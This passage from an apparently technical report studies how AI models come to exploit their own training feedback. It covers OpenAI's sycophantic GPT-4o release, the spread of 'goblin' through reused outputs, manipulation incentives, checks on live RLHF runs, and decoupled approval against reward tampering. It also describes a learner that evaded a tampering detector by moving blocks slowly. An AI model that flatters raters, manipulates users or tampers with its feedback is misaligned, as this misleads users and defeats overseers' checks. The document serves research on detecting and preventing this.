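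The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision its post calls wrong.

OpenAI said it would change how it collected feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second post, it promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the failure, so they do not show how well the new process works.

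Measuring satisfaction over months would catch advice that users come to regret. It would also bring the third condition for an exploited loop closer to being met, because a model rewarded for how users feel months later can increase its reward by changing the users.

### How "goblin" spread

OpenAI's next well-documented case was easier to trace because the habit was much more trivial. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

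After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar, OpenAI checked which phrases the model used often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time. The pattern became much more obvious after GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where the words occurred.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including Nerdy, whose instructions were to act as a playful mentor who undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in ChatGPT's other responses.

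Playful instructions could explain part of that difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared outputs written during training for the same task, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style had the unintended effect of giving higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin".

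The company applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy outputs during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in outputs without the instructions. For instance, if the Nerdy rate rose from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.013% in other outputs would have risen almost fivefold, to about 0.064%, which would still have been too rare for most users to notice.

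OpenAI describes how reuse could then have kept the habit going:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitation.
5. The model that imitates them uses the words more readily.

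A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures under GPT-5.4 fell. Withdrawing it could remove at most two-thirds of these mentions, because the rest came from responses without that personality. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of its data.

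GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did with that personality off. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the fixes came too late. The fine-tuning examples directly taught the model to use the words, whatever personality the user had chosen. OpenAI does not separate the effect of these examples from any lasting effect of the reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

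As a stopgap, the company instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. Such an instruction hides the habit in one product without changing the model.

### What happens when reuse continues

Repeatedly training models on outputs that users picked has a similar effect to reinforcement learning, even if the developer only ever trains models to imitate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of pictures that users picked this way, and a later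 model may train on it.

In their model, a curator sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the curator's preference. (With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.) The next model learns to reproduce the picks. When K is large, one round changes the model's distribution p to

new p(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x))

Over t rounds, training multiplies the starting probability of x by exp(t × r(x)). This gives the best policy under the form of KL penalty that Shapira and colleagues used, with β equal to 1/t. Twenty rounds of picking and imitating therefore have the same effect as full reinforcement learning with a β of 0.05.

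Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with no other training data, the model ends up producing only the outputs that the curator likes best among those it could produce at the start. It stops producing even outputs that the curator likes only slightly less.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some verbal habit, and the curator prefers an answer with the habit over one without it 60% of the time. The odds of the habit then grow by half each round, so it appears in 7% of answers after five rounds, 37% after ten and 97% after twenty.

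New human data can limit this. The table uses the same example, with K still large, but adds human writing in which the habit appears 1% of the time.

| Share of training data that is curated model output | Where the habit settles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% of answers |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% |

The change is sudden because each round of curation makes a rare habit 50% more common. Dilution outweighs that growth if less than two-thirds of the data is model output. A stronger preference for the habit would lower this threshold.

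Ferbach and colleagues also prove a general limit for data of this kind. If the curator picks one output in K, and curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, the model's KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds a fixed bound. When the curator picks one of four pictures, for example, the bound holds if the curated share is below a quarter. At a share of 20%, the divergence is at most ln 4, or about 1.39, which is roughly how far best-of-n sampling moves a policy when it chooses among ten answers. Above the 1/K share the theorem gives no bound, but the model may still be stable.

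They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the selection favoured aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes.

In a more realistic test, the selection favoured images that a classifier could identify with confidence. The rule wasn't based on class, but some classes are easier to identify, and the class proportions grew steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and selection still raised the average confidence before it levelled off.

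The proofs assume that each new model copies its data perfectly and that the curator's preferences never change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the second assumption and lets users' preferences shift along with the model's output. It identifies two dangers, drifting preferences and a loss of variety. Real data still has a stabilizing effect, and the paper gives a method for choosing which data to mix in and how much.

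The drift in OpenAI's case was in the direction the theory predicts, though a reward program did the curating and the case involved only a few generations of models. It does not test how fast the drift happens.

### Working rules for developers

Developers should record where every training example came from, including the model that wrote it, the instructions that model had and the reward that selected the example. OpenAI found the goblins by searching for words, which works only if someone already knows which words to look for. With a record of origin, it could have checked every example shaped by the Nerdy reward for other habits. The record would also show how much of the data was made by people. This is hard to establish for text and images from the web, because large datasets already contain model output, as Ferbach and colleagues note.

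Developers need to check each reward separately. The preference for goblins was not obvious from the total score, but it became obvious when OpenAI compared outputs for the same task under a single reward. The same comparison would show whether a reward based on heart reactions favours farewells, or whether one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours agreement. Developers also need to test changes together, because the GPT-4o changes each looked beneficial on their own.

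Developers should filter examples before reusing them, because an example that enters the fine-tuning data can influence several later models. Filtering for a specific word such as "frog" is easy, though the filter should keep examples that use the word appropriately. Filters for harmful advice are less reliable. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from the conversations that the veto let through, so developers who filter the data still have to examine what the trained model does.

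How long a fix takes to reach users depends on how the developer trains. A large model that is already in training when someone finds a fault will probably still have it at release, as GPT-5.5 did. Developers can list the models that began training before the fix and prepare a temporary instruction for each. If a developer retrains a product's model every five hours, it can correct a known fault the same day. But if staff take two days to notice the fault, as they did with GPT-4o, nine or ten new versions could already have trained on its effects.

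## Testing for a feedback loop and for its exploitation

OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o and the spread of "goblin" only after releasing the models. A trainer can look for such problems earlier by first working out on paper whether the learner's output can raise its score through something the learner should not control, and whether training would reinforce that. Experiments then show whether training has taught the learner to do this.

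### Drawing the paths from output to score

A *causal influence diagram* shows a learner's decision, its score and everything that connects them. An arrow means that the first item directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. Posts also change users' opinions, which affect later clicks.

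The recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on users' opinions if its choice of posts would matter to its score through the change in opinions alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on an item X exactly when the arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the score:

decision → … → X → … → score

The opinions that users held before they saw any posts fail this test. Controlling them would help the recommender, but no arrow leads from its posts to them.

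If the diagram is correct and the path is missing, the system has no such incentive, whatever the numerical values are. If the path is present, some system with the same arrows has the incentive, but the one being tested may not, so the diagram is most useful for ruling out an incentive.

For a chatbot trained on ratings, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the outputs, the people who see them, the data those people produce and the score.
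2. Draw an arrow wherever one directly affects another.
3. Mark whatever the learner should not control, such as a rater's mood or standards.
4. Follow every path from an output to a score and note those that pass through a mark.

Three paths are likely to turn up:

answer → rater's judgement → score

answer → rater's standards → later judgements → later scores

answer → next round's comparisons → new reward model → later scores

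The first path is present in all training on ratings, and the rater's judgement is supposed to depend on the answer. To find flattery, the trainer has to split the rater's judgement into two paths in the diagram, one through the answer's accuracy and one through the rater's pleasure at hearing agreement. A diagram without this split either flags every system trained on ratings or hides the path through the rater's pleasure.

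Everitt and colleagues list other limits of the diagram. It does not show how strong an incentive is, it requires the trainer to know the causes already, and it does not represent relationships that change over time well. It also leaves out side effects. For example, a chatbot might make its raters miserable without raising its score, and the diagram would show no incentive to do so.

### Asking whether training gives credit

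The path test describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. The trainer next has to work out which total the training procedure increases. Everitt and colleagues' method handles one decision at a time, but that decision can be a single answer or the choice of a whole policy. The diagram leaves out later ratings if the decision is one answer scored by its own rating, but includes them if the decision is a policy scored by a month of ratings.

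| Set-up | Suspect path | Does training credit it? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one answer per episode | The answer pleases the rater, who rates it higher | Yes |
| RLHF with one answer per episode | The answer shifts the rater's standards for later answers | Not in the update itself |
| Ratings averaged over two turns | The first reply changes the user's mood at the second | Yes |
| Several runs, with the best monthly score kept | Answers gradually change the users | Yes, through the selection |

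*Partial Agency*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, explains why ordinary training usually would not reward influence on later examples. Suppose a network could make the next example much easier by answering the current one slightly worse, raising its loss on the first by 0.1 and lowering its loss on the second by 1. The total loss would fall by 0.9, but the update for the first example would discourage the manipulation. The update for the second would strengthen whatever part of the network answered that example well, which need not be the part that made it easy.

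Demski compares the parts of the network that benefit without paying to parasites. They do as well on the second example and better on the first, so over time they displace the manipulators. In terms of slopes, if z₂ is the second example and θ the network's settings, the full effect of a small change in θ on the total loss is

slope of first loss + slope of second loss with z₂ held fixed + (effect of z₂ on second loss) × (effect of θ on z₂)

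Ordinary training uses the first two terms and drops the third. Demski calls this a *stop-gradient*, a name borrowed from a colleague. Reinforcement learning over several steps restores part of the third term because it credits an action with later rewards. Butlin makes the same distinction between the two methods in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*.

Demski gives some of the argument's exceptions himself. Manipulation can survive if the same part of the network both causes the easy example and benefits from it, though he considers that situation fragile. It is less fragile if training has produced an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that pursues a goal of its own, because simpler parts may lack the information needed to share in the gains. Demski calls the essay "very rough intuitions" and asks whether anyone can make the argument formal.

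In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that a learner with no reason to influence later examples may still tamper with the current one. For example, a model whose goal had become lowering the stored value of its loss could output a string that exploits a software flaw to overwrite that value. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, since training should favour simpler goals, but Demski agreed that his own argument had not covered this case. The everyday version in RLHF is flattery. A model that is myopic from one prompt to the next can still flatter, because flattery raises the rating of the answer that contains it.

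A second objection was that a network that pursues its goal through every available channel may be simpler than one that ignores some of them, so training might find it first. Demski replied that manipulators should lose in the long run if training penalizes them, but accepted that they might appear in practice. Since real training runs stop well before the long run, this objection seems worth testing in each case.

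One commenter attributed the effect to the assumption that examples are independent. Demski disagreed, because Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that makes no such assumption, also gives a hypothesis no extra credit for having shaped the data. Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which copy successful learners, would favour manipulation by default, but later withdrew the claim. If all the learners share the same data, the manipulation benefits them all equally, including those that sacrificed nothing for it. When each learner has its own users or environment, however, only the learner that made the sacrifice benefits.

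### Telling a stable model from one that steers

A model can change its own data without training having rewarded it for doing so. Perdomo and colleagues separate two cases. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data that candidate brings about:

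stable: θ = arg min over θ′ of E[ ℓ(Z; θ′) ], with Z from D(θ)

optimal: θ = arg min E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z from D(θ)

The stable model has adapted to its own influence, whereas the optimal model has exploited it. This difference again comes from the dropped third term, a connection Treutlein and Hudson make explicit in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A fixed point is a prediction that still matches the predictor's beliefs after everyone has heard it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the prediction with the highest expected score generally isn't a fixed point.

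In the biased-coin example, the stable forecaster settles at θ = 0.2222 and the steering one at 0.25. A trainer who had only the deployed forecaster could tell them apart by refitting:

1. Leave the forecaster in place and record the outcomes.
2. Fit a new forecaster to those outcomes, treating them as given.
3. Compare the two.

Refitting leaves the stable forecaster's prediction at 0.2222 but moves the steering forecaster's from 0.25 to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.225. An out-of-date forecaster also moves when refitted, but it then settles at the stable point. If the original training procedure keeps returning the forecaster to 0.25, that procedure is rewarding influence.

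The gap may be hard to detect. The steering forecast is only 2.5 percentage points too high, and that difference reaches two standard errors only after about 1,280 flips. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data changes too abruptly.

A harmful model can pass this test. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor is stable when the data it induces cannot show that it is suboptimal. If a bank's high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted, the data will confirm its predictions, and refitting will change nothing. To learn the effect of its rates, the bank would have to offer a lower rate to some similar borrowers.

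### Unit tests for the training algorithm

Refitting works for forecasts, which the trainer can compare with outcomes. To test other learners, Krueger and colleagues built two small environments in which exploiting a loop is easy and obvious. If a training algorithm produces a learner that exploits the loop there, the trainer has reason to worry about using that algorithm elsewhere.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number doesn't vary at the next step and is trivial to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2. Repeatedly predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

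The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It cannot observe that move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always costs half a point now and brings one point at the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. With a discount factor above 0.5, cooperation would pay. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the intended behaviour is to defect, and a learner that mostly cooperates has failed. (Cooperation is the fault here because it means investing in future data, which a myopic learner should have no reason to do.)

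Ordinary training passed both tests, with almost no exploitation. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner's reward and discount factor stayed the same.

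With large populations, learners now often failed both tests, because a large population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Short intervals also made failure more likely because they gave the loop more chances to select.

The failures continued even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop's longer time horizon could not fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second cause, a correlation between a learner's current behaviour and the state produced by its earlier behaviour. A learner that has just switched to defecting earns ½ and gets copied. One step later, it is in the worse state its defection produced and earns −½, while steady cooperators earn 0.

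They tested the two causes separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that increased total reward, cooperation appeared only if that total covered more than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, and failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

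A myopic method can go wrong when a learner tends to repeat its actions. Suppose it repeats its previous action with probability q, whichever action that was. Its average reward is then ½ − q for defecting and q − 1 for cooperating. Above q = 0.75, cooperating has the higher average reward, although defecting earns half a point more in every state. But the Q-learning failures required a particular start, with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first state that favoured cooperation. Without those, the learner always ended up defecting.

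Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A cooperator still loses half a point, but the point it creates goes to the next learner in that copy. This restores the free riders in Demski's argument, and selection no longer favours the cooperator. Swapping cut exploitation to near the level of ordinary training and eliminated the Q-learning failures. With ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

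Swapping did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Across 20 trials, adding population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and made the readership and its interests change faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Swapping did not noticeably slow these changes, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the audiences had diverged, so what suited one no longer suited another.

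The same simulation also shows that testing a weak learner can give false reassurance. Among learners with equal accuracy, the outer loop produced more drift only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. A trainer who finds no exploitation in a small model has therefore learned little about a larger one. The unit tests have a similar limit, since one of the learners had a single adjustable number. They can reveal a risky training algorithm, but passing them does not rule out exploitation by a chatbot, whose users offer far more ways to gain.

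### Checks on a live training run

In a real RLHF run, the trainer doesn't know the true reward and can't rerun the raters from the start. Four checks can still provide evidence, each about a different part of the loop.

*Held-out expert grading* compares the reward model's scores with experts' grades of the same answers. At regular intervals, the trainer has the policy answer prompts not used in training. The experts have more time and better tools than ordinary raters, and they don't know which version of the policy wrote each answer. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the experts' grades fall, the policy is overoptimising.

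This does not reveal which path the policy is using, and it fails when the experts share the raters' mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a held-out set from the same pool of raters will hide any bias that the whole pool has. It may also contain less information than its size suggests. In their illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each rater supplies one label, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample is

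1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The standard error of an approval rate near 50% is then about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the 7-point figure only illustrates how large the error could be.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find targeted behaviour. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, 400 random conversations will include about eight with those users, and test prompts with no user profile may include none.

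A *comparison run* is the most direct test of a suspected path. The trainer starts two runs from the same model and cuts the path in one, for example by hiding users' profiles or ending credit at each reply. If the suspect behaviour grows only in the run with the path intact, the path is probably responsible. Han and colleagues trained chatbots with and without a reward for hearts, which allowed this kind of comparison.

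Cutting a feedback path usually also removes something useful. A chatbot without user profiles can't select users to manipulate, but it also can't remember their allergies, so the runs will differ even if neither chatbot manipulates anyone. Runs also differ by chance, so Krueger and colleagues repeated theirs 20 times with matched random seeds. Few developers could afford to do that with a large model. The two runs also need separate raters, because seeing answers from one could shift the standards people apply to the other.

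A *feature-by-feature reward audit* takes one reward at a time and compares its scores for answers with and without some feature, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Suppose an audit covers 200 pairs of answers, one with a compliment and one without, and the reward scores the answer with the compliment higher in 116 of them. That is 58%, or 2.3 standard errors above an even split. An audit of 100 features that don't affect the reward would still produce about five results beyond two standard errors by chance, so the trainer should repeat any positive finding on new prompts.

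The two answers in a pair should differ only in the feature being tested. Otherwise the reward may reflect quality that happens to come with the feature, as it did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment with the word "AI". Even an audit that finds no problems covers only the features someone thought to list. It also misses habits that unfold over a conversation, such as making a user dependent and getting the good ratings later.

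### Re-rating anchor items

The fourth check tests the raters by mixing anchor items in with new work. Because an anchor item stays the same, any change in its ratings must come from the raters, their instructions or chance.

Suppose raters approve 52% of 400 anchor items before training and 59% three months later. If the two sets of ratings are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

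√(0.52 × 0.48 / 400 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The 7-point rise is therefore two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 14 points.

The test becomes sharper if the same person rates each item both times. Much of the variation between independent samples comes from some raters being stricter than others, and this cancels when each person is compared with their own earlier verdict. Only changed verdicts now count. If u items go from disapproval to approval and d go the other way, out of n, the standard error is

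√(u + d − (u − d)²/n) / n

A rise from 52% to 59% means u − d = 28. The strength of the evidence depends on how many other verdicts changed in each direction.

| Changed verdicts | Up | Down | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 (typical of independent samples) | 113 | 85 | 3.5 points | 2.0 |
| 128 | 78 | 50 | 2.8 points | 2.5 |
| 68 | 48 | 20 | 2.0 points | 3.4 |

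The middle row assumes that 32% of verdicts change, the rate at which people reversed their choices after three days in the small study described earlier. The table also treats each item as separate evidence. If 20 people rate 20 items each, one person's change of mood can affect 20 verdicts, so the trainer should calculate each person's change and use those 20 changes as the data. With an average rise of 7 points and a standard deviation of 15 between people, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the rise is again about two standard errors.

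Raters who remember an item may repeat their earlier verdict and hide a real shift. Long gaps between ratings and a large pool of anchors reduce this risk. The mix of anchors can also hide a shift. If approval of flattering answers rises by ten points and approval of plain ones falls by ten, average approval across a set with equal numbers of each will not change.

A shift in standards also doesn't prove that the learner caused it. Raters may have grown tired, received new instructions or used better chatbots at home. A control group can help if its raters judge the same anchors but otherwise see only answers from the starting model. If their approval rises by 2 points over the same period, the learner's outputs account for about 5 of the 7 points. That estimate combines the uncertainty of both groups. With 400 anchors in each group and the variability in the table's last row, 5 points is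 only 1.7 standard errors, so the trainer would need more anchors.

Anchor items miss errors that raters have never been able to see. If a rater overlooks a hidden bug in January and again in April, the two ratings match and the test shows no change in standards.

### Auditing the raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework, first published in July 2026 and revised that September, looks for traces of raters' working conditions in the finished model. Their hypothesis is that strained raters favour answers which offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, mirror the user's feelings and put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

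1. The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. The resulting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On distressing prompts, affected models validate far more than they redirect.
5. On prompts where a model might either refuse or offer support, affected models lean towards support.

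The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and the borderline between support and refusal. The auditor samples at least five answers per prompt from each model, then repeats the test without a system prompt. Programs measure how soon the first validation comes, how often the answer hedges and how much of it uses clinical language. One measure is

validation-to-redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

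An answer with four validating sentences and one suggesting a next step scores 5/2, or 2.5. A generally warm model should be warm on every subject, so the audit looks for a style that appears mainly on the distressing prompts.

This test is still a plan, with no pilot results yet. The proposed pilot would compare three stages of the public model Tulu 3 8B to check whether the measures are reliable and vary between stages as expected. GPT-4o judged the newly generated comparisons used to train Tulu, so even a clear result would not be evidence about tired human judges. Developers may also make a chatbot sympathetic on purpose, which would produce a similar pattern.

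The first prediction is the most useful to a trainer who keeps records of raters' work, and outsiders cannot test it. The trainer could check whether a person's choices drift during a shift or after many disturbing prompts, while accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Drift would support the hypothesis and steady choices would count against it, but showing that strain caused the drift would take an experiment that assigns people to different conditions.

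### When the check becomes a target

A check on a model is independent only if its results aren't used to train or select the model. If the trainer adds the experts' grades to the reward, the policy learns to get high grades from those experts. Using the grades to choose among finished models has a weaker effect of the same kind. Selection is an outer loop around training, and Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can reward behavior that the inner training does not.

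Choosing the version with the highest expert approval inflates its score, even if no version has learned to impress the experts. Suppose ten versions are equally good and experts approve half the answers from each. With 400 graded answers per version, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the highest-scoring version will score nearly 4 points above its true approval rate on average. A trainer who reports that score as the result of the check overstates the model's quality. Selection will also favour a version that has learned to impress the experts.

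Developers use checks in this way. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o failure that it would let behavioural problems block a release, and Cursor tests each new version of Composer for regressions before users get it. Blocking bad releases is a good use of a test, but each decision based on the test makes it less independent. The trainer can keep a second set of prompts and graders out of all decisions, use it rarely, and replace it once its results have influenced which model to keep.

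## Removing the learner's gain from influencing its feedback

A trainer who finds an exploited feedback loop has to remove the learner's gain from exploiting it. Fresh labels, a KL penalty and better tools for raters make it harder for a bad output to raise the score, but they rarely eliminate that gain. The designs in this section aim to eliminate it even when nobody notices the learner influencing its feedback.

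There are two ways to stop a learner from gaining by influencing its feedback. The trainer can ensure that nothing the learner does changes what it will be scored on, or can let the learner affect its feedback but give it no credit for doing so. Context swapping uses the second approach by passing the benefit to a different learner. Three other designs also withhold credit, but without moving learners around.

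### Asking about an action the learner did not take

Ordinary training gives the learner feedback only on actions it has carried out. If an action corrupts the feedback, the trainer's honest opinion of that action never gets through. The trainer could insist on scoring every action before the learner takes it, but that would be very slow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a quicker method:

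1. The learner draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action, the *query*, independently from the same policy.
3. The trainer reports how good the query would have been in that situation, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the report. The action that the learner carried out gets no credit.

Suppose honest work merits a score of 0.6 and interfering with the feedback merits 0.2, but interference makes every report read 1. The policy interferes 10% of the time. Ordinary feedback scores work at 0.6 and interference at 1, so the learner learns to interfere. With decoupled approval, a report is equally likely to be false whichever action it is about, and the average scores are

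work: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

interference: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

Work stays ahead at any rate of interference below 100%, but its lead shrinks as honest reports become rarer. If the policy interfered 90% of the time, the lead would be only 0.04.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for interference that adds some amount c to the report, whatever the query was. If g is the direction that makes the query more likely, the average update is

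E[ (true score + c) × g ] = E[ true score × g ] + E[c] × E[g]

The last term factors into the average of c times the average of g, because c depends on the action, g depends on the query, and the learner drew the action and the query independently. The average of g is zero, so the interference drops out, much as constant extra praise does under COACH.

The protection weakens when interference favours itself. Suppose it now makes the report read 1 for interference and 0 for work. If the policy interferes with probability p, the average scores are

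work: 0.6(1 − p)

interference: 0.2(1 − p) + p

At p = 10%, work still scores higher than interference, 0.54 to 0.28. The scores are equal at p = 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, and at p = 40%, interference scores higher, 0.52 to 0.36. Above 29%, each update makes interference more common, which biases the next reports further. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. They suspect that decoupling can still succeed while these actions are rare, but they have not proved it.

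Flattery is a self-aggrandizing action. A rater has to read a flattering answer to judge it, so asking about an answer the learner did not send gives no protection. Decoupling would help if an answer made its reader more generous towards every answer, but it would help less if the answer made plain replies seem cold.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where the learner collected apples. The room stored each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the learner could push or throw. The table gives the share of episodes in which the displayed feedback was wrong by more than 10 points, and the average true return. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

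| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, far-sighted | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the learner could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

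The last row suggests that learners bump into the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes, so decoupled policy gradients removed all the measurable excess above that rate. Most of the improvement came with myopic approval alone. Those learners threw a block if they met one on the way to an apple, but they did not seek blocks out. But the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so better feedback may explain part of the gain. Each result is an average of two runs.

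The penalty failed because the learner learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught every episode in which a separate learner tampered. The learner trained against it began moving each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Drawing queries independently is not always enough either. In a small example with two actions, the better action had a true score of 1 and the worse a true score of 0, but the worse action added 10 to the next report. Q-learning with independent queries still tended to prefer the worse action. When the policy leaned towards that action, it both took it and asked about it more often, so queries about it tended to coincide with inflated reports.

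Uesato and colleagues fixed this by giving less weight to queries that the policy was more likely to make. The learner preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 of 100 without it and none of 100 with ordinary approval.

The main drawback is that the trainer has to judge actions whose results nobody will see. The theory also assumes that these judgements are accurate. The learners in the 3D room practised for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could score.

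### Learning an objective that the learner cannot steer

A learner that acts while it is still learning what people want may gain by influencing its feedback so that it learns an objective that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent answers. The child can earn a reward of 10 after settling on banking, but only 1 after settling on medicine.

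Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose its objective by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's behaviour can change which objective it will learn on average. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost it 1 point under both objectives, because the remaining 9 points (10 − 1) are more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father.

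A process is *uninfluenceable* if the objective depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions do not change. With R for the objective and w for a possible state of the world,

P(R | what the learner has seen) = sum over w of P(R | w) × P(w | what the learner has seen)

The learner's actions can affect how much it knows about w, but not which objective goes with w. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, since asking either parent only reveals an answer that was already settled.

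Even if a learner can't change its average objective, it can still gain from influencing its feedback. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two objectives, so that its objective becomes for the other side to win. Each objective still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

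Armstrong and colleagues repair a riggable process by basing the objective on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, a trainer could tell a learner to pursue the objective that someone would have written down an hour from now if the learner had never been switched on. The learner can still write down an objective itself, but doing so gives it no evidence about what the person would have written.

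In the career example, the default was to ask the mother, so the true objective became whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues tested the fix on a grid of 12 squares, with money on one side of the start and a stethoscope on the other. The father stood closer than the mother, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The table shows both learners' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Original learner | Repaired learner |
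|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

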